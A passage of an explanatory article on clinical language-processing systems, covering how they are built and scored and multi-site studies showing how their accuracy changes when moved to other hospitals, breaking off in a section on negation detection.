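# Loss of accuracy in clinical language-processing systems moved from research into practice

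## How clinical language systems are built and tested

Clinical language-processing systems are programs that classify, summarise or write clinical text, extract information from it, or use it to make predictions. Hospitals want them because most of a patient's record is unstructured, so database queries can't use it. Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, put the unstructured share of health-record data at about 80%, counting images as well as text. Developers normally test a system on a fixed set of research notes. A system that is highly accurate on those notes can become less accurate at another hospital, a few years later, or once real users start working with it.

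### Notes and the jobs done on them

A note is any free-text document in a patient's record, from a one-line triage entry to a discharge summary of several pages. A German standard list has more than 400 types of clinical document, according to Hahn (2025) in *Clinical document corpora*. Discharge summaries usually have complete sentences and marked sections. Progress notes from intensive care often contain long runs of digits with no labels to distinguish a ventilator setting from a vital sign, as Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems*. They also examined some 50 million notes from US rheumatology practices. The average note was 30 words long, and some had dates as early as 1800 or as late as 8018. Radiology and pathology reports tend to be more formal, while notes that clinicians write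 during a consultation are full of clipped sentences, misspellings and private abbreviations.

Searching clinical notes for keywords is not enough. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* (Dong, Delange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a French note that records seven years of smoking, an attempt to stop in 2020 and a recent relapse. A program has to work out the sequence of these events to conclude that the patient smokes now.

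The most common task for clinical language systems is extraction, which turns prose into fields such as a drug and its dose. Kayira and colleagues reviewed 226 studies of cancer notes, published between 2014 and March 2024, and 174 of them involved extraction. Classification gives a whole note or patient a label, such as "metastasis" or "no metastasis". De-identification finds names, dates and other identifying details so that a hospital can remove them. Prediction estimates whether something will happen later, such as a recurrence within two years.

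Two other tasks, summarization and note drafting, produce new text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* (2025) distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the record, from abstractive summaries, which use newly written ones. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) lists its typical errors as mistranscription, omission and fabrication.

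### Three ways to build a system

The oldest method is to write rules by hand. A developer lists the terms for a condition and adds patterns for context, so that the system treats the condition as absent when "no" or "denies" appears shortly before the term. Rules require no labelled training notes, but they do require someone who knows how the hospital's clinicians write, and they work only as long as clinicians keep writing that way. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, studied 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), all produced with one template. Their rules looked for exact matches to the template's permitted wording. Radiologists had sometimes edited the text or added remarks, and in 420 reports at least one field no longer matched the template. The rules reached an F1 of 0.81 (a combined score from 0 to 1, explained below),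 against 0.98 for the best large language models (LLMs).

The second method is to train a model on labelled notes. Since about 2019, developers have usually taken a language model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it on a few hundred or thousand labelled examples. The model learns whatever wording goes with each label in those examples, including both medical terms and local habits such as headings, stock phrases and abbreviations. It learns little about anything the examples rarely contain. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a French model, CamemBERT, on sentences from Rennes University Hospital and scored above 0.94 (F1 averaged over the categories) for five of six conditions. For the sixth, family history of cancer, some categories had very few labelled sentences, and the trained model scored 0.73 while hand-written rules scored 0.94.

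The third method is to give an LLM written instructions, with no task-specific training. This helps most where clinicians phrase the same thing in many ways. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026) reports that LLMs far outperformed search patterns on the items with the most variable wording in Japanese primary care notes. A commercial model given a few examples scored 0.875, and a smaller open model fine-tuned on 500 notes scored 0.906, a difference that could be due to chance.

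An LLM that is given instructions is not trained on the local notes, but developers may have revised those instructions several times to fit them. *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes* (2026) compares two prompts for one small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. The model's F1 score for identifying treatment with fluoropyrimidines, a group of chemotherapy drugs, was 0.889 with basic instructions and 1.000 with a prompt based on an analysis of its errors. A prompt refined in this way is fitted to one hospital's note-writing habits, much as a set of rules is.

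In practice, developers combine the methods. Fink and colleagues got their best result, an F1 of 0.99, by running the rules first and sending an LLM only the fields where the rules failed.

### Annotated corpora, and why few of them circulate

Researchers score these systems against an annotated corpus, a set of notes that people have labelled with the right answers. They begin with an annotation guideline, the written rules on what to label and how, such as whether "possible pneumonia" counts as pneumonia or whether a parent's diabetes counts. Two clinicians then label the same notes independently, and a third settles the disagreements, as in *Assessing the Performance of Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems* (2021). The resulting labels become the reference standard.

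Researchers check the labels by measuring how often the annotators agreed, usually with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of notes where chance alone would give 70%, kappa is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The Rennes team required a kappa of at least 0.8 and revised its guideline when agreement was lower. *Evaluation of Natural Language Processing for the Identification of Crohn Disease–Related Variables* (2022) explains that a low value means either that the text is hard to interpret or that the guideline is unclear. A low value also limits the score anyone can expect from a system. In that Crohn's disease project, the guideline let annotators answer "yes" only when the text stated the fact, never by inference. A hospital that allowed inference would give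 the same system a different score on the same notes.

Few hospitals share the result, mainly because of privacy. Under the US "safe harbor" rule, a hospital must remove 18 types of identifier before it releases notes, and outside users normally sign a data use agreement. European law has no such list, and Hahn reports that German hospital administrations usually block release because they fear legal trouble. He found 32 distinct corpora of real German clinical documents, almost all closed to outsiders.

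English-language research has therefore relied on two collections. The first comes from the i2b2 challenges, now called n2c2, which are competitions in which many teams work on the same de-identified notes. n2c2's *Data Sets* repeatedly lists Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, as a source. Fewer notes are available now than when the challenges ran. The 2010 challenge had 349 training notes and 477 test notes from three institutions. According to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2019), 170 and 256 remained after the University of Pittsburgh's notes were withdrawn. Later scores on "the 2010 corpus" are thus not strictly comparable with those of the original entries. The 1,000 psychiatric notes of the 2016 challenge are no longer available.

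The second collection is MIMIC. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, all from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Three underscores replace every identifying detail, so the text differs in at least that respect from the notes a system would process on a ward.

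Researchers elsewhere are trying to fill the gap. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) presents real emergency notes, while *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French* (2026) avoids the privacy problem by having people write reports about invented patients. Hahn thinks there is still too little research on how closely such substitutes resemble real notes.

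### What the scores measure

Suppose a system reads 1,000 notes to find patients who have had a fall. The reference standard contains 100 true cases.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the note | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| System does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system reads 1,000 notes, of which 100 are true cases, and flags 120 notes, 80 of them correctly. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 80/100, or 0.80. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of its flags that are correct, here 80/120, or 0.67. PPV depends on the system and on prevalence, the share of notes that are true cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all notes classified correctly, is 94% here, but a program that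 never flagged anything would score 90%, so researchers seldom rely on accuracy for uncommon findings.

F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV), does not show which kind of error a system makes. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran open models from 2024 on the notes of adults admitted to a Calgary hospital. Llama-3-70B had a mean sensitivity of 0.96 and a mean PPV of 0.70, while phi 4 had a mean sensitivity of 0.81 and a mean PPV of 0.77. The harmonic means of those averages are close, at about 0.81 for Llama-3-70B and 0.79 for phi 4. Yet phi 4 missed nearly a fifth of the conditions, while Llama-3-70B missed about 4% but produced more false positives. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, found 97% of the conditions, but six in ten of its positive calls were wrong.

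Measured accuracy also depends on whether a system is scored by mention, by document or by patient, as Tamang and colleagues distinguish. A system that misses two of three mentions of a fall in one patient's record scores poorly by mention but perfectly by patient.

Many systems give each patient a risk score instead of a yes or no, and someone must choose the threshold for an alert. AUROC sums up performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and random guessing gives a value roughly equal to the prevalence. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same system. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for detecting kidney obstruction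 in infants from ultrasound images, and reported an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of only 0.58 on the same images.

Neither measure shows whether the predicted risks are accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals whose AUROC stayed near 0.75 from 2003 to 2012 while they increasingly overestimated patients' risk.

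Summaries and drafted notes have no single right answer to score them against, so reviewers compare each text with its source and record what is missing, wrong or invented.

### From internal test to live use

An internal test uses held-out notes from the same source as the training notes. The simplest form is a random split. In cross-validation, researchers divide the notes into, for example, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. The result shows whether the system has learned something beyond the particular notes it trained on. It is a fair estimate of accuracy on more notes of the same kind, provided that no copied text appears on both sides of the split; the Rennes team deleted duplicate sentences first for this reason. Because the test notes share the training notes' authors, templates and patients, an internal test can't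 estimate accuracy at a different hospital. Of the 226 cancer studies, 161 took all their documents from a single institution, and random splits were the general practice.

An external test uses notes from a place that supplied no training notes. One good result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the system will work as well elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that other researchers tested in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87, so a test in one place could have made the model look weak or strong.

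The next step is a silent run, in which the system processes live data but clinicians do not see its output. This can expose faults that do not appear in tests on stored data. When Kwong and colleagues silently ran their kidney-image model in their own clinic, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The patients were somewhat younger than before, but most of the problem came from the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the files brought the AUROC back to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent run. A new note template or a changed export from the record system could cause a similar failure in a text model.

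The value of a silent trial depends on how well the system's output is checked. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) covers 75 such studies. Most reported technical metrics, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true on site.

Live use follows and can also proceed in steps. For AI that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) proposes a small early study with clinicians, then a randomised trial, then continued surveillance.

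### A new place, a later time, a new use

Moving a system into practice can mean any of three changes, and the system may stay accurate after one but not another. The categories here adapt those in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which separates changes of time, place and clinical context.

Patients, templates and abbreviations differ from site to site, and only local staff understand some of the abbreviations. A hospital considering a system needs evidence from tests at a new site, because results from the developer's own wards cannot show how the system handles these differences.

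A system can lose accuracy over time even at the hospital that built it, because treatments, patients and record software change. Developers can test for this by holding back the most recent notes from training, instead of a random sample.

A new use can involve different patients, as when a system built for adults reads children's notes. It can also involve real users for the first time, who ask questions in their own words, overlook alerts or sign drafts without reading them closely. Using a system can even distort measurements of its accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues note that if an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm.

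Researchers have studied some of these changes more than others. Of the 226 cancer studies, 21 tested their systems on outside notes, and one used test patients from a period that did not overlap with the training period. Two described a system used in clinical practice, and one of those was a pilot.

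## The same system tested at another hospital

The most direct way to test whether a system works at another hospital is to run the finished system on that hospital's notes and compare its score with the original one. Researchers have done this since the 1990s, with results ranging from no measurable loss to complete failure on particular items. Some ran the system unchanged, while others first adjusted it to the new notes, so their scores may hide poor performance before the adjustment.

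### MedLEE in New York and Boston

MedLEE, a program written for Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York, converted the text of medical reports into coded findings. It read that hospital's chest X-ray reports about as well as physicians did. *Unlocking clinical data from narrative reports* (Hripcsak, Friedman and colleagues, 1995) compared the program with a panel of physicians in detecting six conditions in 200 reports. MedLEE identified 81% of cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 98% of non-cases unflagged (its specificity). The physicians averaged 85% and 98%.

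In 1998 researchers ran MedLEE on 200 chest X-ray reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, this time looking for seven conditions, and again compared it with physicians. Its accuracy dropped slightly, and the difference from the physicians became statistically significant (p = 0.011). The researchers then adapted their interpretation of MedLEE's codes to local practice, without changing MedLEE itself, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

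Some of the loss had therefore come from how a case was defined, which the program's users could change without changing its rules. The physicians also disagreed with each other. Pairs of them differed on at least one condition in 22% of the reports, because they interpreted findings differently, disagreed about the likelihood or degree of disease, or made coding errors. A program can more easily match a group of readers who disagree this much.

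### Influenza rules exchanged between Utah and Pittsburgh

When a system is tested only in one direction, from its original hospital to a new one, a drop in accuracy could come from a weakness in the system or from a peculiarity of the new hospital's notes. Ferraro, Ye and colleagues therefore tested in both directions between Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (*The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, 2017). Two teams, forbidden to communicate, each wrote rules to extract the same 70 findings that point to influenza, such as reported fever or a sore throat. Each team had 200 emergency department notes from its own hospitals, 80 of them labelled. The researchers then ran both sets of rules on 200 new notes from each health system.

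One outside group of four nurses labelled all the test notes, following a single annotation guideline. Agreement between the nurses was the same on both sets (kappa = 0.81), so differences in labelling are unlikely to explain the results.

| Rules from | Notes from | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 | AUROC for influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Utah | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Pittsburgh | Utah | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
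| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Utah | Pittsburgh | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers fed the extracted findings into a statistical classifier that estimated each patient's chance of having influenza. They tested it on a year of emergency visits, 182,386 in Utah and 238,722 in Pittsburgh.

Almost all the loss occurred when the Utah rules were applied to Pittsburgh's notes, where they missed nearly half the findings. In Utah, the Pittsburgh rules detected slightly fewer findings than the local rules but made fewer errors, and the classifier worked equally well with either set of rules.

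Ferraro and colleagues traced most of this to section headings. The Utah developer had written rules that first used headings to identify each part of a note, and these covered about 150 variants. Pittsburgh's notes had 15 types of heading, and the Utah rules recognised none of them, so the program skipped large stretches of relevant text. The Pittsburgh rules ignored headings, processed the whole note, and often searched for a term without its surrounding words, so unfamiliar phrasing affected them less. Even on Utah's own notes, the extra work there had not produced a better F1.

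Separating influenza from other flu-like illnesses was harder. On Utah's patients, the classifier's AUROC was 0.70 with Utah's rules and 0.75 with Pittsburgh's. On Pittsburgh's patients, it was 0.77 with Pittsburgh's rules and 0.65 with Utah's.

The same group also tested whole detection systems, rules and classifier together, at each other's sites. Ye, Wagner and colleagues (2017) report in *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* that the Pittsburgh system's AUROC fell from 0.95 in Pittsburgh to 0.94 in Utah, while the Utah system's fell from 0.93 in Utah to 0.87 in Pittsburgh. They blame the larger drop on findings that the Utah rules missed. Two hospitals that had each seen only one of these results would have reached opposite conclusions about whether influenza detection moves easily between health systems.

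### Asthma and heart ultrasound: what unchanged rules missed

The Mayo Clinic built a rule-based system that reads a child's notes and decides whether the child meets a fixed set of criteria for asthma. Researchers tried it at Sanford Children's Hospital, which used a different record system. The study included 298 children from each institution. With the original rules, the F1 was 0.937 at Mayo and 0.813 at Sanford. After the researchers refined the rules for Sanford's notes, the F1 there rose to 0.908.

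They also measured how similar the two collections of notes were. On a scale up to 1, similarity was 0.971 for asthma-related concepts but only 0.669 for individual words. The main types of note that mentioned asthma also differed. Clinicians at the two institutions were recording much the same medical facts in different words and different types of note, and added rules can repair that kind of mismatch.

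*Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018) reports a stricter test of the adapted system, on 297 Sanford children whose records were not used to adapt it. The system identified 74 children as having asthma and a human reviewer identified 72, with 66 in common, giving the system a sensitivity of 92% and a PPV of 89%.

A rule-based system for heart ultrasound reports lost much more accuracy. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) built EchoExtractor to pull measurements and descriptions from these reports, such as the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. *Unlocking echocardiogram measurements* describes running the system on 63 million documents from the VA, the largest integrated health system in the United States. On the VA's own ultrasound reports, the system's average PPV was 0.98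 and its average F1 was 0.84.

Adekkanattu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Portability of an NLP System for Processing Echocardiograms*, installed the system at Weill Cornell Medicine, the Mayo Clinic and Northwestern Medicine, and deliberately changed nothing. Installation took less than a day at each centre. Reviewers checked the output against 200 reports per centre (200 in each of two file formats at Mayo), and against another 200 from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston collection. The VA had designed the system for 27 items. The researchers scored 24, because a first look at Weill Cornell's reports turned up none of the other three. Only four items had an F1 of about 0.90 or more at all three centres. They are the first four in this selection of F1 scores:

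| Item | Weill Cornell | Mayo | Northwestern | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic valve leakage | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Left atrium size | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mitral valve leakage | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Tricuspid valve leakage | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Ejection fraction | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Aortic valve narrowing | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Left ventricle width, filled | 1.00 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
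| Mitral valve area | 0.11 | absent | 0.48 | absent |

The causes were often trivial. Mayo's reports sometimes put a semicolon between "ejection fraction" and the number, but the rules were written for a colon, which caused about half of the missed values. Mayo's doctors also often used the phrase "sclerosis without stenosis", which none of the rules covered, and this caused 58% of the missed assessments of mitral valve narrowing. Northwestern's tables used partly abbreviated terms, such as "LV Size-end systole", that were not in the system's dictionary. In the MIMIC reports, the system mistook the first three letters of "available" for an abbreviation of aortic valve area.

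Weill Cornell's tables printed a normal range beside each measurement. Where nobody had measured the mitral valve area, the system extracted the normal range as the patient's result, and did so in 94% of reports. This was the most dangerous kind of error in the study, because the false value looks just like a real measurement.

Most errors were omissions, however. For 20 of the 23 items that appeared in Northwestern's reports, at least 95% of the values the system returned were correct, but for 12 of the 23 it found fewer than half of the values present. The same happened with the Utah influenza rules in Pittsburgh, where their PPV was still 0.80 but their sensitivity fell sharply. Rules usually return nothing when the wording is unfamiliar, so a hospital that checked only the values such a system returned would see few mistakes and could miss the problem.

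Adekkanattu and colleagues thought that adding each centre's own terms to the dictionary would recover many of the lost items, but did not test this. The Mayo scores leave out the tables in Mayo's reports, which the system could not read reliably, so they probably overstate the system's accuracy there.

### Rule-based systems that held up

Hand-written rules have also transferred successfully to other hospitals. *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms* (Han, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested a Mayo Clinic system for hip replacement notes at the University of Michigan and the University of Iowa. The system extracts the surgical approach (the side from which the surgeon reached the joint), the fixation (which parts of the implant the surgeon cemented) and the bearing surface (the materials that rub together). At Mayo, its accuracy was 99.2% for approach and 90.7% for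 fixation.

The Michigan researchers scored the system against a state joint replacement registry. Without changes, it identified the surgical approach correctly in 96.6% of 507 test operations and the fixation in 95.7% of 256. They then reviewed its errors on a separate set of training notes, added keywords and gave priority to the sections that describe the procedure. On the same test operations, accuracy rose to 99% for approach and 98% for fixation. One local fix was for the phrase "posterior THA (total hip arthroplasty) precautions". The original rules treated "precautions" as a sign of doubt and discarded the phrase, but at Michigan it reliably meant that the surgeon had used the posterior approach.

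Han and colleagues expected the task to carry over between hospitals because surgeons use largely the same keywords for approach and fixation. The fixation scores are less impressive than they look because the system labels an operation "uncemented" whenever the note does not mention cement, and 226 of the 256 Michigan test operations were uncemented. A program that labeled every operation uncemented would have scored 88%. Of the 30 hybrid operations, in which the surgeon cements only one part, the unchanged system identified 23 and the refined one 26.

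The Iowa test was much smaller, with 50 notes used to refine the system and 50 to test it. The refined system scored 100% for approach, 98% for fixation and 92% for bearing surface. Of the 50 test operations, 49 were uncemented and the system got the only hybrid one wrong, so answering "uncemented" every time would have given the same fixation score. The refinements for bearing surface included changing the default answer to suit the mix of implants at Iowa. This is reasonable for local use, but the default would need to be revised if the hospital changed its implants.

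A system that looks for social problems in clinical notes has to handle less standard wording. In *Generalizability and portability of natural language processing system*, Magoc, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested rules for detecting financial insecurity and unstable housing at a second institution. Chris Harle, one of the researchers, said in a talk for the Regenstrief Institute that the rules search for key words and phrases written by doctors and nurses, and that they had first worked in Indiana. Eddy reports in *AI NLP models extract SDOH data from clinical notes* that the new notes came from patients in Florida.

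The researchers ran the rules on more than 6 million notes from a six-month period. The rules flagged about 13,000 notes for financial insecurity and 19,000 for housing instability. Reviewers read 10% of the flagged notes and an equal number of unflagged ones. After the researchers adjusted the rules to local note templates and the vocabulary of newly emerged diseases, every measure, including sensitivity and PPV, was above 0.87 for both problems.

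The PPV is convincing, because the reviewers read a sizeable sample of the flagged notes. The sensitivity is much less certain. Suppose that 90% of the 13,000 flags for financial insecurity were right and that the rules missed a case in 1% of the other 6 million notes. A sample of 1,300 flagged and 1,300 unflagged notes would then contain 1,170 cases found and 13 missed, a sensitivity of 99%. Across all the notes, however, the rules would have found 11,700 cases and missed about 60,000, a sensitivity of 16%. The real share of unflagged notes with a missed case may have been far lower than 1%, but a balanced sample of this size can't show whether it was.

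*Development and assessment of a natural language processing model* covers similar housing rules in three health systems, and the researchers modified the rules to suit each system's data and workflow. They point out that clinicians often imply a social problem without naming it, for example by remarking that a patient sleeps on a friend's couch. No list of standard terms will catch all such remarks.

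Rules have needed less adjustment for conditions that doctors everywhere describe in much the same way. A pneumonia system described in *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system* did particularly well on a second institution's chest imaging reports and emergency notes without any modification, and adding a few rules improved its accuracy on other notes. The widest check of this kind, in *Early-stage COVID-19 pandemic observations on pulmonary embolism using nationwide multi-institutional data harvesting*, had reviewers at 12 health systems read 2,400 radiology reports, half of which the software had marked positive. The software was right about 98% of the reports, and the researchers judged it adequate at every site. The sample was balanced here too, but the distortion should be smaller because clots are far more common in scans ordered to look for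 them than money worries are in ordinary notes.

### Trained models

A trained model has no list of terms that local staff can inspect and extend, but it might handle new wording better because it does not depend on exact matches. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* (Xie, Terman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with BERT-type models that the University of Pennsylvania had fine-tuned on 700 notes by its epilepsy specialists. The system classifies each patient as free of seizures, still having them, or impossible to classify. It also extracts the words that give seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure.

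The researchers ran the system, without further training, on 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Agreement with human judgement fell by at least 0.12 on the classification task and by at most 0.02 on the two extraction tasks.

The system reads only 1,506 characters of each note, starting at the section on the patient's recent history. Many Michigan notes had no such section, so without an adjustment the models would often have received the wrong passage. Before the test, the researchers searched those notes for phrases such as "the patient was last seen" and used the opening of the note where they found none.

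The extraction result may also somewhat overstate the system's accuracy. At Pennsylvania, three annotators had marked each of the original notes, and the researchers measured how much the system's text overlapped with theirs. At Michigan, one reviewer judged whether the system's answers were right. A reviewer can accept a plausible answer that they would not have chosen independently.

Xie and colleagues found that the system lost more accuracy on notes from outside the epilepsy specialty at the same Pennsylvania hospital than it had on epilepsy specialists' notes in another state. They tested it on 100 notes by neurologists who were not epilepsy specialists and 100 by clinicians outside neurology. Classification agreement was 0.17 lower for the neurologists than for the epilepsy specialists, and a further 0.12 lower for the clinicians outside neurology.

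The F1 score for seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on notes from outside neurology than on the specialists' notes, but this increase is misleading. Only 7% of the notes from outside neurology stated a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the system was good at returning nothing when no frequency was stated. When a note did state one, the system's extraction was significantly worse than on the specialists' notes.

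Results on the Pennsylvania notes may partly explain the split result at Michigan. There, classification was more often right when the text around the key sentence resembled the training notes, whereas extraction depended more on the key sentence itself. Epilepsy specialists in two hospitals may well record seizure counts in similar words but organise the rest of the note differently. The researchers could not check this at Michigan because the notes had to stay there.

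In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on operative notes from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus to fill in fields of a national heart surgery registry. Its accuracy on common procedures did not drop at two other hospitals in the same health system, even with no extra training. The F1 score was 0.886 on the main campus, and 0.887 and 0.924 at the other two hospitals.

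Coronary bypass made up almost half of the operations at the two hospitals, compared with 35% on the main campus, and some of their surgeons worked only at those two. But all three sites belong to one organisation and fill in the same registry under the same definitions, so this was a milder test than a move to an unrelated hospital. It also left out 58 of the registry's 94 usable fields, which each applied to fewer than 5% of operations, because the two hospitals had too few of these cases. These rare fields were the hardest for the model, whose average F1 on them was only 0.30 even on the main campus.

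An older model for identifying rheumatoid arthritis performed only modestly worse at two new sites. Ye and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.97 at Partners HealthCare in Boston, 0.92 at Northwestern and 0.95 at Vanderbilt. Each new site used different software to extract findings from its notes, and the researchers adjusted for this by scaling the findings to the number of diagnosis codes in a patient's record.

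### Large language models

LLMs are trained on far more varied text than earlier models, which should make them less sensitive to one hospital's phrasing. Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, tested this under demanding conditions, though the result is hard to interpret. They fine-tuned Mistral-24B, an open model, to identify conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure in patient records from a sleep clinic in Bern. The model's F1 across six groups of conditions was 0.92 on 250 Bern records. They then ran it on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV without changing the model or its instructions.

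This test took the model from German notes to English ones, and from a sleep clinic to a general hospital in Boston. The labels changed as well, so the test can't isolate the effect of the move. Two doctors labelled each Bern record, and a third settled their disagreements. For MIMIC-IV, the researchers derived the labels from billing codes and scored only broad categories, because the finer subtypes were recorded inconsistently. If a hospital doesn't bill for a condition that the discharge summary mentions, a correct answer counts as a false positive. However, broad categories also make the task easier. Deng and colleagues describe the exercise as a stress test, not a head-to-head comparison.

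Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, using human labels at two institutions. They gave 46 LLMs the same instructions and asked them about 29 conditions in 180 notes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 200 from MIMIC-IV. Nobody had trained the models on either set of notes, so neither was a home site. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, had the best F1 for both sets combined, at 0.725. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.722 and GPT-4 0.703, differences that could be due to chance. All of these models were already old when the study appeared in November 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

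The study is more useful for showing how much two sets of patients can differ. Anaemia from blood loss appeared in one of the 180 NIH notes and 53 of the 200 from Boston. A model that found 80% of such cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other notes at both places would have a PPV of about 85% in Boston and 8% at the NIH, so a difference in prevalence alone can change F1 between hospitals.

The labels may also have contributed to these differences. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston notes, both under the same senior radiologist. If one labeller inferred conditions from drugs or laboratory results more readily than the other, that would change both the apparent prevalence and the models' scores.

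### Different labels, and notes chosen in advance

In most of these comparisons, a lower score at the second hospital could mean that the unchanged program was less accurate on its notes, or that the people who labelled them applied a different standard. Doctors differ even when they label the same reports. Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999), in *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, asked 24 physicians from two sites to judge which conditions were present in chest X-ray reports. The reliability of a single physician's labels, where 1 would be perfect, averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 depending on the condition. A difference of a few points between hospitals is therefore hard to interpret when only one person labelled the notes at each.

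Laboratory results avoid the problem of interpretation, but hospitals also differ in whom they test. In the influenza study, doctors ordered a specific influenza test at about 3.5% of emergency visits in Utah and 0.8% in Pittsburgh. The researchers counted every untested patient as not having influenza, so some of the apparent false alarms in both places may have been untested patients who had it.

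Labelling was unusually well controlled in the exchange of influenza rules, because the same nurses labelled both sets of notes using the same guideline. Differences in labelling are therefore unlikely to explain the sharp drop in the Utah rules' sensitivity. The semicolon errors in Mayo's ultrasound reports are equally clear evidence, because anyone can read the missed value in the text. This kind of error analysis can show that a system has failed on a hospital's notes even when the two overall scores are not comparable.

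All of these tests used stored notes that researchers had selected and prepared. The hip replacement system received only notes on hip replacements in these tests. Han and colleagues separately gave the refined version notes on 523 keyhole hip operations, for which it should have reported no surgical approach. It reported one for 58 of them. In a working hospital, someone would have to filter out such notes before they reached the system.

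Lee and colleagues also traced one missed valve replacement to their data extraction, which had picked up an unfinished operative note instead of the final version. For the ultrasound study, Mayo staff wrote a program to extract the text from PDF files and removed the charts before running EchoExtractor. A hospital that used the system every day would have to maintain that step and repair it whenever the report format changed.

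## Experiments that train on one set of notes and test on another

When a finished system loses accuracy at a second hospital, the new notes may be harder, or the system may have learned patterns that hold only at the first hospital. A corpus-swap experiment can separate these explanations. Researchers train the same method on each of two or more annotated corpora and test every resulting model on every corpus, so only the notes and their labels change.

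A model's internal test score, here called the home score, shows how well the method can do on a given corpus. If a model trained elsewhere scores much lower on the same test notes, the difference must come from the training notes or how people labelled them, rather than from the difficulty of the test.

### Negation in four corpora

Clinicians routinely record what a patient does not have, and a system that can't tell "no wheezing" from "wheezing" will record symptoms the patient doesn't have. NegEx, the best-known tool for detecting negation, dates from 2001 and works from lists of phrases. As *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* (Skeppstedt, 2011) describes, NegEx treats a finding as negated if a phrase such as "no signs of" appears within six words before it, or a phrase such as "unlikely" within six words after it. Another list contains phrases that only look like negation,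 such as "not certain if". In the original test, three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the negations that NegEx correctly found.

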